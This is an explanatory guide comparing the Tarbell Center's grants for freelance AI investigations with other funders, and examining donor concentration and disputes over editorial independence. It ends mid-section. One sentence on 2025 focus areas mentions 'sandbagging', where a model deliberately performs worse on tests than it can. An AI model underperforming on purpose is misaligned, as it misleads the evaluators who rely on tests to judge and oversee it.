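# Grants for freelance investigations into AI: the Tarbell Center's reporting grants and their alternatives

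## What a reporting grant is and how Tarbell's works

A reporting grant is money a funder gives a journalist or small team for a specific story or series, which is then published by a news outlet that the funder does not run. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a US nonprofit, makes such grants for stories about artificial intelligence. Both freelancers and staff reporters can apply, and grants in 2026 ranged from $1,000 to $20,000.

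Funders offer reporting grants because outlets usually pay freelancers a fee for the finished article, and that fee stays much the same whether the reporting took a week or four months. Investigations tend to take months because they involve records requests, travel, sources who need long persuading, and leads that go nowhere. A freelancer who takes one on for an ordinary fee can easily lose money. Staff reporters still receive their salary during an investigation, but their editor has to do without the other stories they would have filed.

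Tarbell's account of the problem comes from its own fundraising appeals. In *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, an appeal from the grant programme's early days, it estimated that there were "just a few dozen full-time AI reporters" and wrote that in-depth investigations were "falling by the wayside". In a 2025 appeal, it argued that most newsrooms cannot spare the time and money to investigate AI companies or their lobbying, and that even attentive technology desks will put model releases and funding deals ahead of slower developments. It also blamed weak coverage on journalists' scepticism that AI could transform society within 20 years or endanger it. That last point is a view about AI, and a reader can accept the argument about newsroom budgets without sharing it.

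Tarbell gave no count to support its estimate of a few dozen reporters, and the estimate is now old. In November 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews nonprofits, was unsure whether the field needed more investment, since there was "a lot more tech reporting and more every day". His review appears in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants. But there can be plenty of daily technology news and still too few long investigations, which the grants are meant to fund.

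Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022 and is still its executive director. It began as a fellowship scheme, the Tarbell Fellowship, which Crosson launched a year after founding a charity called Training for Good, according to an earlier fundraising page on Manifund, a site where donors back charitable projects. By October 2024 Tarbell was also offering grants. Most of its money comes from safety-aligned funders, who give because they think advanced AI could cause very large harms. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement".

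Tarbell now supports journalism in four forms:

- A reporting grant pays for one story or series, and the journalist goes on working wherever they already work.
- A fellowship pays a reporter for a whole year, with three months of training and then nine months as a reporter in a host newsroom.
- A residency buys a senior writer time to report on AI or study it, without tying the money to a single story.
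- An institutional grant goes to a news organisation, team or programme, and no individual reporter applies for it.

According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, the fellowship is divided into training and placement. The institutional grants are the newest of the four, not counting a pilot that Tarbell had planned for 2026. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reported the launch of the full programme in October 2026. Tarbell also founded Transformer, a publication that covers AI for people in government and industry.

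Tarbell often combines these forms in its totals. In its 2025 appeal, it counted more than 50 journalists supported through fellowships, grants and residencies. It also listed 25 fellowship placements and, separately, more than 25 projects supported by grants. One was an investigation into the defence company Anduril's ambitions in the United Kingdom, published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico.

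### From pitch to payment

Applicants for a reporting grant pitch through a form on Tarbell's website and may send several pitches. Staff writers, editors, producers and freelancers anywhere in the world are eligible. A background in AI or technology reporting is desirable but optional, according to *Original reporting on artificial intelligence and its impacts grant*, the Global Forum for Media Development's notice for the July 2026 round. But Tarbell tends to fund only people who have already written at least one piece of the kind they propose. The grants therefore suit an experienced investigator who is new to AI better than an AI specialist who has never run an investigation.

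Applicants submit a budget with their pitch. The grant can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's time (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). Tarbell used the same wording in all four of its rounds in 2025 and 2026. This is probably the most valuable term of the grant for freelancers, because time is usually the largest cost of an investigation and the one that an outlet's fee covers worst. It matters less to staff reporters, whose employers already pay for their time.

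The site fundsforNGOs, which reposts funding calls, described the terms of Tarbell's March 2026 round. Under those terms, Tarbell weighs a story's potential impact, the audience it could reach, the applicant's experience and whether the plan and budget are realistic. It prefers stories that are likely to appear in established, influential outlets, where both decision-makers and large audiences will see them.

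That preference is in slight tension with another of Tarbell's stated aims. In its early appeal, Tarbell promised to fund stories "that would otherwise go unreported", but an influential outlet that is keen on a story may well report it without a grant. The two aims are compatible in one common situation, when an editor wants the story and will print it but will not pay for the months it takes. A pitch that shows this gap between the fee and the cost meets both aims, while a pitch for a quick explainer in a rich magazine meets only the first.

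Applicants do not need an outlet to apply, though Tarbell encourages having one. To be paid, they need a letter of interest, in which an editor states that the outlet would consider publishing the story, without promising to publish it. GFMD's notice for the September 2025 round, *Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*, lists this condition, and the March 2026 terms repeat it. The outlet must also be able to accept grant money for stories.

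A freelancer therefore pitches Tarbell, is selected, gets a signed letter from an editor, and is then paid. This order makes it easier to approach editors, since "I have a grant if you are interested" is an easier email to send than a bare pitch. But the freelancer also risks winning a grant and receiving nothing because no editor will sign the letter.

Tarbell was more lenient at first. According to *Tarbell Grants 2024 for Journalists Interested in Artificial Intelligence* (Ogar, 2024), applicants to the October 2024 call who had no editor's letter could ask Tarbell to consider the piece for Transformer or to help pitch it elsewhere. The 2025 and 2026 calls specify established outlets, and the letter became a condition of payment. This is harder on freelancers without contacts, but it means an editor outside Tarbell has to take an interest before Tarbell pays. Under the older terms, Tarbell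 could in principle have both funded and published a story.

### Rounds, amounts and subjects

The 2024 call had a rolling deadline. Since then Tarbell has taken applications in rounds, with deadlines on 31 May and 14 September 2025 and on 8 March and 12 July 2026. It announced each round four to six weeks before the deadline, which leaves little time for someone who still needs to find a story and an editor.

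In 2025 grants ranged from $1,000 to $15,000, although Roush (2025), in *Tarbell Center providing grants for AI reporting*, added "and occasionally more" for the May round. The upper figure rose to $20,000 for the round announced in January 2026 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*). The programme is small. In its 2025 appeal Tarbell planned to give out $350,000 in reporting grants that year, enough for about 23 grants of $15,000. It hoped to give out $800,000 in 2026, enough for 40 grants of $20,000, if it could raise the money from donors.

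No later round of reporting grants appears to have opened by early December 2026. Tarbell is accepting applications for institutional grants until 11 December, but only from newsrooms and media ventures, so a freelancer with a single story to report has to wait. Going by the last two years, the next round of reporting grants would open in early 2027, though four dates are not much evidence for a regular schedule.

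Each round comes with a list of subjects that Tarbell particularly wants. The September 2025 list had five and both 2026 lists had six. Here they are with the closest equivalents side by side:

| Focus areas, 2025 | Focus areas, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Investigations into frontier AI companies | Accountability reporting on frontier AI companies |
| National and international AI policymaking | AI policy and politics |
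| Integration of AI in governments and militaries | AI in government and militaries |
| Future of work and society in the age of advanced AI | AI labor impacts |
| AI capabilities, safeguards, and evaluations | – |
| – | AI explainers and analysis |
| – | AI developments in China |

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is one that builds the most capable models. Four of the areas carried over with new wording, one of them narrowed from "work and society" to labour.

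The most technical area, evaluations, disappeared. Evaluations test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. In 2025 Tarbell suggested several stories about them, including a profile of the organisations that test models, a comparison of benchmark scores with how useful models are in practice, and a story on "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could.

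Tarbell still appears to want such stories. In its early appeal it gave the difficulties of AI evaluations as an example of a good explainer, so a pitch on the subject fits under the 2026 heading for explainers. A story about a company that tested its model badly is accountability reporting. The two additions are not quite new, since explainers had their own heading in the 2024 call and the policy heading in that call already covered China. A clearer loss is the 2024 heading "Harms from AI", which covered topics including deepfakes and racial bias. By September 2025 no heading had that name, and a reporter with such a story now has to connect it to a company, a government or the workplace.

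### Two other sources of money

The nearest equivalent is the Pulitzer Center's AI Reporting Grants. The Pulitzer Center is a nonprofit that supports journalism around the world, and staff and freelance journalists in any country can apply. Its grants differ from Tarbell's mainly in what they cover. According to *AI Reporting Grants*, a notice on the Effective Altruism website, they pay for hard costs (out-of-pocket expenses such as travel and records) but not salaries or equipment purchases.

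A freelancer might need $4,000 for travel and documents and three months to do the work. The Pulitzer Center's scheme could cover the $4,000, but the freelancer would have to rely on the outlet's fee or savings to fund the three months. Tarbell's could cover the $4,000 and pay for some of the freelancer's time. For a staff reporter with the same story, the two schemes would provide nearly the same support.

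In other respects the Pulitzer Center is the easier funder to deal with. It reviews applications on a rolling basis, according to the page for its *AI Accountability Network*. It does not ask for receipts, according to its answers to applicants, although one of its editors checks in with the reporter from time to time. Photographers, audio journalists and documentary filmmakers can apply on the same terms as writers. Tarbell mostly funds written work but describes itself as open to other formats.

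The two organisations also differ in focus. The Pulitzer Center asks how people design, sell and deploy AI systems in communities around the world, with policing, medicine, welfare and hiring among its examples, and it especially encourages proposals from the Global South. Tarbell's list begins with the companies that build the models and the politics around them. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, a September 2026 announcement about its separate fellowship, the Pulitzer Center accused large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and stressed AI's present effects. Tarbell seems unlikely to put the matter that way, given who funds it. But the two organisations' interests overlap considerably. A story about a government that buys an unreliable system to decide welfare claims would suit either funder, and the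 choice would probably depend on whether the reporter needed to be paid for their time.

The Fund for Investigative Journalism supports investigative stories on any subject, including AI, and says that most of its grants go to freelancers. For its January 2026 deadline, it offered up to $10,000 for a full investigation and seed grants of up to $2,500 for early reporting (*Grant proposals due Jan. 30; workshop sessions available*). A seed grant can help a reporter who has a tip find out whether there is a story in it. The Fund also offered applicants individual 45-minute sessions on their proposals, something the Pulitzer Center says it is too small to offer.

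The Fund's conditions are stricter than Tarbell's. Applicants need a letter of commitment, in which an editor states that the outlet will publish the story if it meets the outlet's standards. Book authors need a signed contract instead. The story must appear in English in an American outlet, and an international story must also have a strong American angle or come from a reporter based in the United States. A freelancer in Nairobi investigating a data-labelling firm for a Kenyan newspaper therefore cannot use the Fund, but could apply to Tarbell or the Pulitzer Center. A freelancer in Chicago with a commitment from a magazine editor could apply to all three.

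## Whether editors publish the funded stories

A grant can pay for an investigation, but an editor still has to publish it, and freelancers often struggle to get either the funding or an editor's commitment without already having the other. According to NYU Journalism's *FAQs for the Reporting Award*, few publications would assign a story if it was unclear who would pay for the reporting. Sometimes an editor likes the idea but has no budget for it, and tells the writer the piece would be possible "if you had a way to pay for the travel".

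Funders, in turn, worry that the stories they pay for won't be published. The Fund for Investigative Journalism refuses to pay for projects "that might never find an audience", and says it has no capacity to find outlets for finished work. A freelancer may therefore get stuck if an editor wants funding secured first and the funder wants an editor's commitment first.

### Who needs an editor, and when

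The Fund for Investigative Journalism asks for a letter of commitment with the application, while Tarbell asks for a letter of interest only after it has picked the winners. New York University's journalism institute gives its Reporting Award to writers even if they have no editor. Type Investigations, an American nonprofit newsroom, has editors who commission stories from independent reporters and then work with them to place each story with a partner outlet, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

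| Scheme | Editor's backing | Usual amount | Pay for the reporter's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell reporting grants | Letter of interest before payment | $1,000–$20,000 | Yes |
| Fund for Investigative Journalism | Letter of commitment with the application | Up to $10,000 | Often a small stipend |
| NYU Reporting Award | None | $6,000–$10,000 | No |
| Type Investigations | None needed to apply | $3,000–$6,000 | Yes, and the outlet should pay a further fee |

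A story can fail before an editor takes it on, or months later, when the editor rejects the draft. The schemes divide the cost of these failures differently.

With the Fund for Investigative Journalism, the freelancer bears most of the early risk. Unless they first win one of the Fund's small seed grants, they have to research the story well enough to convince an editor before the Fund gives them any money. Even then, the editor's letter of commitment doesn't guarantee publication. The Fund's sample wording makes clear that the letter is not an "ironclad contract", and the editor can still refuse a draft they think falls short. If that happens, the Fund has probably already paid for much of the reporting, and the freelancer loses the outlet's fee.

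Tarbell is easier on freelancers at the start, because if no editor will sign a letter, they lose the time they spent pitching but not months of reporting. Once Tarbell has paid, it carries more risk than the Fund does, because a letter of interest doesn't commit the editor to anything, including space or money for the story. By the time the draft arrives, that editor may have changed jobs, or a rival may have published the same findings. AI stories are especially vulnerable to delay, since a model that was new when the freelancer pitched may be out of date six months later.

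If an editor drops the story at that stage, the freelancer keeps the pay for their time unless Tarbell asks for it back. GFMD's notice for the July 2026 round lists no rule on repayment, so a freelancer would be sensible to ask before accepting a grant.

The NYU award leaves most of the risk with the writer. Instead of requiring a letter from an editor, the judges choose projects partly by estimating how likely the finished piece is to find a strong outlet. The award covers only expenses, so a writer could spend months on a 5,000-word article, the length NYU Journalism expects of a print piece, and earn nothing for that time if every editor declined it. The award committee also waits until a reputable outlet has published the work before deciding whether it is acceptable. The award is better suited to someone with another income. Staff writers can apply with a story their own publication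 will not fund or publish, as long as they can explain how they will find the time.

Type Investigations takes on the most risk itself. Its editors guide the reporting, and its staff check the facts and vet the story for legal problems. It then edits the drafts jointly with the partner outlet and also publishes the story on its own site. After putting in this much work, it has a strong reason to find an outlet for the story. But the budgets are small, and part of the freelancer's income still depends on the partner. The story must also have a clear American connection and appear first in an American outlet. Type Investigations warns that a reporter based abroad who has never worked for an American outlet is "a long shot".

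The help with placement also means the funder edits the story. Tarbell could not offer this without breaking its promise to leave editorial decisions to the outlets. A freelancer who has a good American story but knows no editors might therefore do better with Type Investigations. One who knows an interested editor with no budget would usually do better with Tarbell, which can pay more and asks less of the editor in advance than the Fund does.

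### The stories that have appeared

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had counted more than 25 grant-funded projects by September 2025, and it named three of them. One was the Anduril investigation, and another was a Le Monde piece on how to evaluate the safety of AI models. Le Monde published it around the time of the 2025 AI summit in Paris, when editors had an obvious reason to want it.

The third was "Power Hungry", an MIT Technology Review project on AI's energy use that was a finalist for a technology reporting prize. The main story took six months, according to the magazine's own account in the Online Journalism Awards' *Power Hungry*. Casey Crownhart and James O'Donnell interviewed dozens of experts and did calculations for different models and prompts to estimate the energy use and emissions of a single text, image or video request. The magazine says OpenAI and Google later released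 figures in line with these estimates.

The reporters were much less sure about the future. According to FlowingData's *unknowable energy footprint* (2025), a post on a site about data and charts, the main takeaway from their story was that nobody can project AI's energy use with certainty because companies do not disclose what they are building. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had made the same complaint and suggested ways, such as anonymised sharing, for companies to release more data without exposing trade secrets.

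"Power Hungry" was an ambitious story that reached a large audience, but it is weak evidence that the grants work for freelancers. Crownhart and O'Donnell were senior reporters at the magazine, so they already had salaries and an editor. Tarbell did not say how much it gave. If the grant was within the usual 2025 limit of $15,000, the magazine must have covered most of the cost of the two reporters' six months of work. The magazine might have published a version of the story without the grant.

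In a separate fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center listed twelve stories it was proud to have supported, including these three. It did not say which came from grants and which from fellowships, or which of the journalists were freelancers. Four of the stories ran in Time, The Information and The Guardian, where Tarbell had placed fellows, so they may be fellows' work. The stories in Fast Company, FedScoop, Solomon and WIRED are more likely to have come from grants, because Tarbell did not name those outlets among its host newsrooms.

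Two of these are the kind of story a freelancer might pitch. FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, used material on the code-sharing site GitHub to show that a federal agency was interested in Elon Musk's AI tool Grok. Solomon, a Greek investigative outlet, reported that an American AI company had dodged fines and defied regulators across Europe. If Tarbell did fund these through grants, its preference for influential outlets doesn't exclude specialist ones, and a freelancer need not wait for a letter from a famous magazine.

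In June 2026, Roush pointed applicants to a list of earlier grant-funded stories on Tarbell's website. Freelancers can look up the bylines to see how many of the stories came from other freelancers. That count would be more useful to them than the total of 25, which includes both staff reporters and freelancers.

### Why a high publication rate would prove little

Tarbell did not say in its appeals how many of the funded projects had been published, how many people had applied or how many stories reporters had dropped. The Fund for Investigative Journalism is a little more open. It reported 67 new grants in one announcement, but that count does not show how many of the stories were published.

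Even a 95% publication rate for the stories Tarbell funds would be weak evidence of how much its grants help. Likelihood of publication is one of Tarbell's criteria, according to fundsforNGOs, and Tarbell pays only once an editor has shown interest. Both steps remove stories that were unlikely to be published, so the rest should have a high publication rate whether or not the grants make much difference.

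The publication rate depends on whether it is measured from applications, selections or paid grants. Suppose 200 people apply, Tarbell selects 20, 16 of those get a letter from an editor, and outlets publish 15 of the resulting stories. Tarbell could accurately report that 15 of the 16 stories it paid for, or 94%, were published. But a quarter of the winners would have published nothing, and only 7.5% of applicants would have ended up with a funded, published story. A freelancer deciding whether to spend a week on an application most needs the 7.5% figure, while a donor would want to know about the four winners who found no editor.

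None of these rates would show what would have happened without the grants. A better test would follow the applicants who narrowly missed selection. Tarbell would have good evidence that its money matters if most of them gave up or published something much thinner, but the grants would be adding little if most published their stories anyway at similar length and depth. Tarbell already has the applicants' names, and searching for their stories would take a few days.

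The total amount of money is no better a guide. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) puts Tarbell's giving over the previous four years at about $400,000, mostly for early-career programmes and individual reporting projects. This is probably too low, because the reporting grants Tarbell planned for 2025 alone come close to that sum, and six fellowship stipends at the maximum of $70,000 would exceed it. The article is an AI-drafted summary of a report by Tani, and it may present a yearly figure as a four-year one. In its 2025 fundraising, Tarbell put the size of its grants programme at $400,000 a year.

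Fellows have an advantage over freelancers because they work inside a newsroom with an editor who assigns them stories, but this doesn't guarantee publication either. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that Semafor took on a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani, Semafor's own media editor, gave no reason. This is only one case, so it is weak evidence about fellowships in general.

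### Outlets that refuse outside money

A freelancer with a grant and an enthusiastic editor can still fail to get a story published, because some outlets do not accept outside funding for stories. Tarbell's terms exclude these outlets. The editor who likes the pitch may not be the person who decides on funding, so a letter of interest does little to secure publication if the outlet's lawyers or standards editors have not seen the funder's name and later object to it.

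Some editors may also be warier of Tarbell than of other funders, because many of its donors have strong views about AI. In the same article, Tani advised editors to "think twice" before welcoming journalists paid by an outside organisation with an ideological point of view. Tani was writing about fellows, who spend months in a newsroom and may cover dozens of stories. A grant for a single investigation gives editors less to worry about, because they can check one draft closely and know from the start who paid for it. Still, an editor who shares Tani's concern could reasonably turn down a grant-funded story about an AI company while accepting Tarbell's money for an explainer.

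Other outlets will take the money but have a policy against crediting funders. The Fund for Investigative Journalism expects a credit with the story and in the outlet's social media posts about it, but will discuss this if the outlet forbids credits. Leaving out the credit is riskier for a story about AI companies. NBC News had to add a note to a Tarbell fellow's article after OpenAI complained about who had paid the reporter.

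The Fund lets its grantees take money from elsewhere if they disclose it in the application and budget, so a freelancer could in principle use a Tarbell grant for their time and the Fund's for travel and records. The editor would then need to approve both funders, and the easiest time to name them is in the first pitch, before anyone has spent money on the story.

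## Whether the reporting is independent of the donors

An editor who hesitates over Tarbell's money may worry that donors will interfere with the text, that their views will affect which stories get funded, or that readers who later learn about the money will distrust a story even if nobody interfered with it. Tarbell addresses interference with a firewall, a rule that donors have no say in what journalists report or how they report it. It addresses distrust with disclosure, a published note telling readers who paid. Neither measure does much to stop donors' views from affecting which stories get funded.

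That gap matters more for reporting grants than for fellowships, although most of the public criticism concerns fellows. Tarbell chooses the fellows but leaves their coverage to the host newsrooms, whereas with a reporting grant it chooses the story. Speaking about fellows in 2025, Tarbell's director, Crosson, told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". That would be harder to say about grants, because each pitch comes with an angle and Tarbell decides which pitches to fund.

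### Who pays Tarbell

Nearly nine-tenths of Tarbell's money comes from one donor. Manifund's database entry on the Tarbell Center lists 17 grants since 2022, worth $25,993,457 in total:

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
| Everyone else | $39,193 | under 1% |

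Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, manages the fortunes of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

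The total is approximate. A civic technology directory's page on the Tarbell Center lists the same four sources and several that the database omits, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and ACX Grants. The database also still counts $28,650 that Tarbell has returned. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that Tarbell's website put the Future of Life Institute's gift between $100,000 and $1 million, which is consistent with the $150,000 figure.

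Fox News put Coefficient Giving's support at more than $4.7 million, only a fifth of the database's number. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) repeated the figure in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026). Fox may have missed a large recent grant, which would also explain how Tarbell went from asking donors for $6.4 million in 2025 to promising newsrooms $10 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving is the largest donor on either figure, as Tarbell acknowledges.

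Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, according to 凤凰网. Critics can point to his financial interest as well as his opinions, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Tarbell funds investigations of both.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has returned money on principle at least once. In September 2026 it gave back $28,650 from donors on Manifund because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That was about 0.1% of what Tarbell has received, whereas refusing money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) would mean closing most of its programmes. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the donors on Manifund, disliked how hard Tarbell was trying to raise money from other funders, but the effort seems worthwhile for a grant-maker that wants journalists to trust it.

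### What the safeguards cover

Crosson says Tarbell has two firewalls. Abu-Fadel reported that one separates the donors from Tarbell's work and the other separates Tarbell from the newsrooms it funds. Tarbell also names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support.

Freelance grantees get a similar promise. Creative Writing News, which reposted a call for pitches, says recipients have complete autonomy over their reporting and donors do not influence editorial decisions. It also says an independent panel of five experienced journalists evaluates applications. The panel includes Sharon Weinberger of the Wall Street Journal and Scott Rosenberg, formerly of Axios.

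Calling the whole panel "independent" is generous, because two of its members have ties to Tarbell. Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer, Tarbell's own publication. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the publication's main funder and says that it covers AI on the view that the technology may soon transform society and could pose large risks. Casey Newton co-hosts a show that received one of Tarbell's institutional grants in October 2026. Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through the newsletter Platformer, and co-host Kevin Roose said that Tarbell did not interfere editorially. This doesn't suggest that either judge picks pitches to please a donor, but a panel without Tarbell staff would better protect the choice of stories from donor influence.

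Tarbell's threshold for naming donors is high by the standards of nonprofit newsrooms. ProPublica discloses donations of $5,000 or more, and the Center for Public Integrity's *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires the center to name anyone who gives $250. Gifts below Tarbell's threshold can matter when they come from someone journalists write about. In 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several Tarbell journalists had approached for articles, recommended a donation of $10,000, just under the threshold. He praised the journalists for asking critical questions and making fewer factual errors than most reporters. The gift was public because Manifund listed it, and Tarbell later returned it with the rest.

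Tarbell can ask for a disclosure, but the outlet decides whether to print one. A disclosure that names only Tarbell may not tell readers much, since few will know who funds it. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) advises newsrooms not to "limit the disclosure to an intermediary source through which the money passed". Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, was writing about tools that AI companies pay for, but his advice applies just as well to a story that Coefficient Giving pays for through Tarbell.

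The Center for Public Integrity and Transformer follow a more useful rule of disclosing the relationship whenever a funder appears in a story. A freelancer with a Tarbell grant can do the same by comparing Tarbell's donor list with the organisations named in the draft and sending any matches to the editor before publication. This check takes a few minutes. NBC News got into trouble because it didn't have a disclosure in place from the start.

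### The NBC News case

In October 2025 NBC News published a story by a Tarbell fellow about OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it. Tarbell paid the fellow's salary, and one of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, funds Tarbell.

OpenAI complained privately to NBC News. The complaint was about who had paid the reporter, not the reporting, according to Tani's account that December. NBC News then quietly added a note about the connection. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani, and the newsrooms Tani contacted declined to comment on the record, but people familiar with the arrangements said the outlets' own editors supervised the fellows.

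Crosson answered that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said that the foundation had no involvement in coverage decisions and that it believes AI has enormous potential but could also pose unprecedented risks. Before joining the foundation, Bajekal was executive editor of Time, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows. A specialist in the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

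Tani thought that fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but urged caution because public trust in the media is low.

Crosson was right that OpenAI's complaint gave no reason to doubt the story's facts, but readers should still have been told about the connection, as OpenAI argued, however small the Future of Life Institute's share of Tarbell's budget. NBC News could have published the same story with a note disclosing the connection, and OpenAI would have had much less to complain about.

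### A dispute that reached a grant

A later controversy involved Tarbell's money for a single story. On 17 November 2026 the New York Times announced that Jasmine Sun would write for its opinion section and produce a weekly AI newsletter. The next day, as Anthropic priced its shares for its stock market debut, the paper published Sun's essay about what Anthropic's employees believe. According to 凤凰网, summarising a report by the American site ZeroHedge, the essay did not mention that Sun had received money from organisations with links to Anthropic.

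Most of the criticism concerned the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. It had paid Sun $50,000 as a reporter in residence in the first half of 2026. It had also bought $1.5 million of Anthropic shares from FTX's bankruptcy sale in 2024, and they were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. The Omidyar Network said its residents have full editorial autonomy. Sun had separately received support from Tarbell. Crosson replied that Tarbell had paid for an August story about data centres, not for the Times essay, and that the story disclosed the support.

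Nobody produced direct evidence that a funder had influenced the essay, and nobody appears to have accused the data-centre story of bias. No public dispute over the content of a grant-funded freelance investigation seems to have arisen so far. That may be only weak evidence that the grant-funded reporting is independent, since critics have paid far more attention to the fellows.

Freelancers can find it hard to judge how long they should keep disclosing a grant. A single grant for a story about data centres seems a weak reason to add a note to every later article about AI. The reason is stronger when the article is about a company in which the grant-maker's main donor invested. A freelancer can let the next editor decide, but only by telling them about the old grant.

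### Whether choosing the stories tilts the coverage

The serious criticism of Tarbell is that its choice of pitches tilts coverage towards its donors' view of AI risk. Tarbell depends on those donors, and its funding decisions affect which investigations exist, even if nobody breaks the firewall and nobody at Tarbell reads a draft.

Suppose 40 good investigations need money, and 20 would leave readers more worried about AI and 20 less worried. A funder picks 12 of the worrying ones and 4 of the reassuring ones. All 16 stories could be accurate, and newsrooms could make every editorial decision, but readers would still get three worrying investigations for every reassuring one.

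The premise about the donors is correct. Moskovitz signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Bajekal was open about Coefficient Giving's views.

Tarbell also chooses the pitches, and there is some evidence that it shares its donors' concerns. In the 2025 appeal where it blamed weak coverage partly on journalists' scepticism, Tarbell also said that without strong AI journalism, people would miss "warning shots" for AI risk and companies could ignore their voluntary safety commitments. It wanted every major newsroom to have a team with a deep understanding of the large risks. An appeal to safety-aligned donors will naturally stress what those donors care about, so it doesn't prove how the judges score pitches. But a journalist who doubts the risks could reasonably wonder whether Tarbell sees those doubts as a legitimate position or as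 a gap in their knowledge.

The claim that Tarbell's choices decide which stories exist is weaker. Tarbell's focus areas are broad enough to cover labour, the military and China, and an outside editor also has to want the story. But the editor is only a partial check, because a grant lowers the story's cost to the outlet. An editor who likes two investigations equally will choose the one that comes with $15,000. Freelancers may also look up Tarbell's donors and pitch only the ideas they think those donors would like.

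The best-known attempt to test whether coverage as a whole has tilted is poor. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, but it gave no counts. It also did not compare the fellows with other reporters at the same outlets, who might have covered those topics just as often.

The newspaper's examples fit its argument only partly. They include deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy use of data centres, which worry many people who have never thought about extinction. The newspaper also acknowledged that some fellows wrote favourable stories and that negative headlines attract more readers. Editors therefore have a commercial reason to run negative AI stories whoever pays the reporter. The *Washington Examiner* returned to the subject in September 2026. *Anthropic allies are behind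 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) tied organisations that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic. That claim concerns who funds the organisations and does not settle whether donors influence coverage.

A fair test of whether the grants favor the donors' views would compare the stories Tarbell funded with the pitches it rejected, and with AI investigations that other funders supported. The second comparison matters because investigative reporters look for wrongdoing, so almost any collection of investigations will make its subject look bad. Even a large bias would affect only a few dozen stories a year, which is a tiny share of AI coverage but could be a substantial share of the long investigations, which few other funders pay for.

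### Criticism from the opposite direction

OpenAI's allies think Tarbell's money makes coverage too alarmed. Other critics think alarm about extinction serves the AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful and distracting from the harm AI does now. The Pulitzer Center came close to this view when it complained about "extinction narratives", and in the same sentence it accused large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking". It did not name Tarbell, which is not a technology company, but someone who agreed with the remark could object to Tarbell's grants for almost the opposite reason to OpenAI's.

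The Pulitzer Center has donors with interests of their own. The funders of its AI Accountability Network include the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network, which held the Anthropic shares at issue in the Sun dispute. A freelancer who rejects Tarbell because of its links to Anthropic's investors would not fully avoid such links at the Pulitzer Center.

OpenAI also funds journalism, on a similar scale. Tofel estimates that it has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, partly through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, both occasional clients of his. That is many times what Microsoft or Google has given. Tofel thinks OpenAI probably sees the money as marketing that might also soften demands for regulation.

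OpenAI is a subject of the coverage, whereas Coefficient Giving is mainly a foundation with opinions about AI. Tofel worries much less about philanthropy from individuals who grew rich on AI than about direct corporate money, partly because there will be many such donors with varied motives. That reason applies less to Tarbell while one foundation supplies 89% of its money.

Tofel has often seen editors stay independent of their funders, but warns that larger sums bring a greater temptation "not to bite the hand offering it". For a freelancer, even $15,000 may be a large part of a year's income, and annoying the funder could mean losing the next grant.

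### Two awkward pitches

A freelancer might want to investigate Coefficient Giving's influence on AI policy. Politico published a story of this kind in 2023, reporting that a group Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" was paying for fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. On paper, such a story fits Tarbell's heading for AI policy and politics. A panel of journalists would assess it, and the donors would have no say in whether Tarbell funded it.

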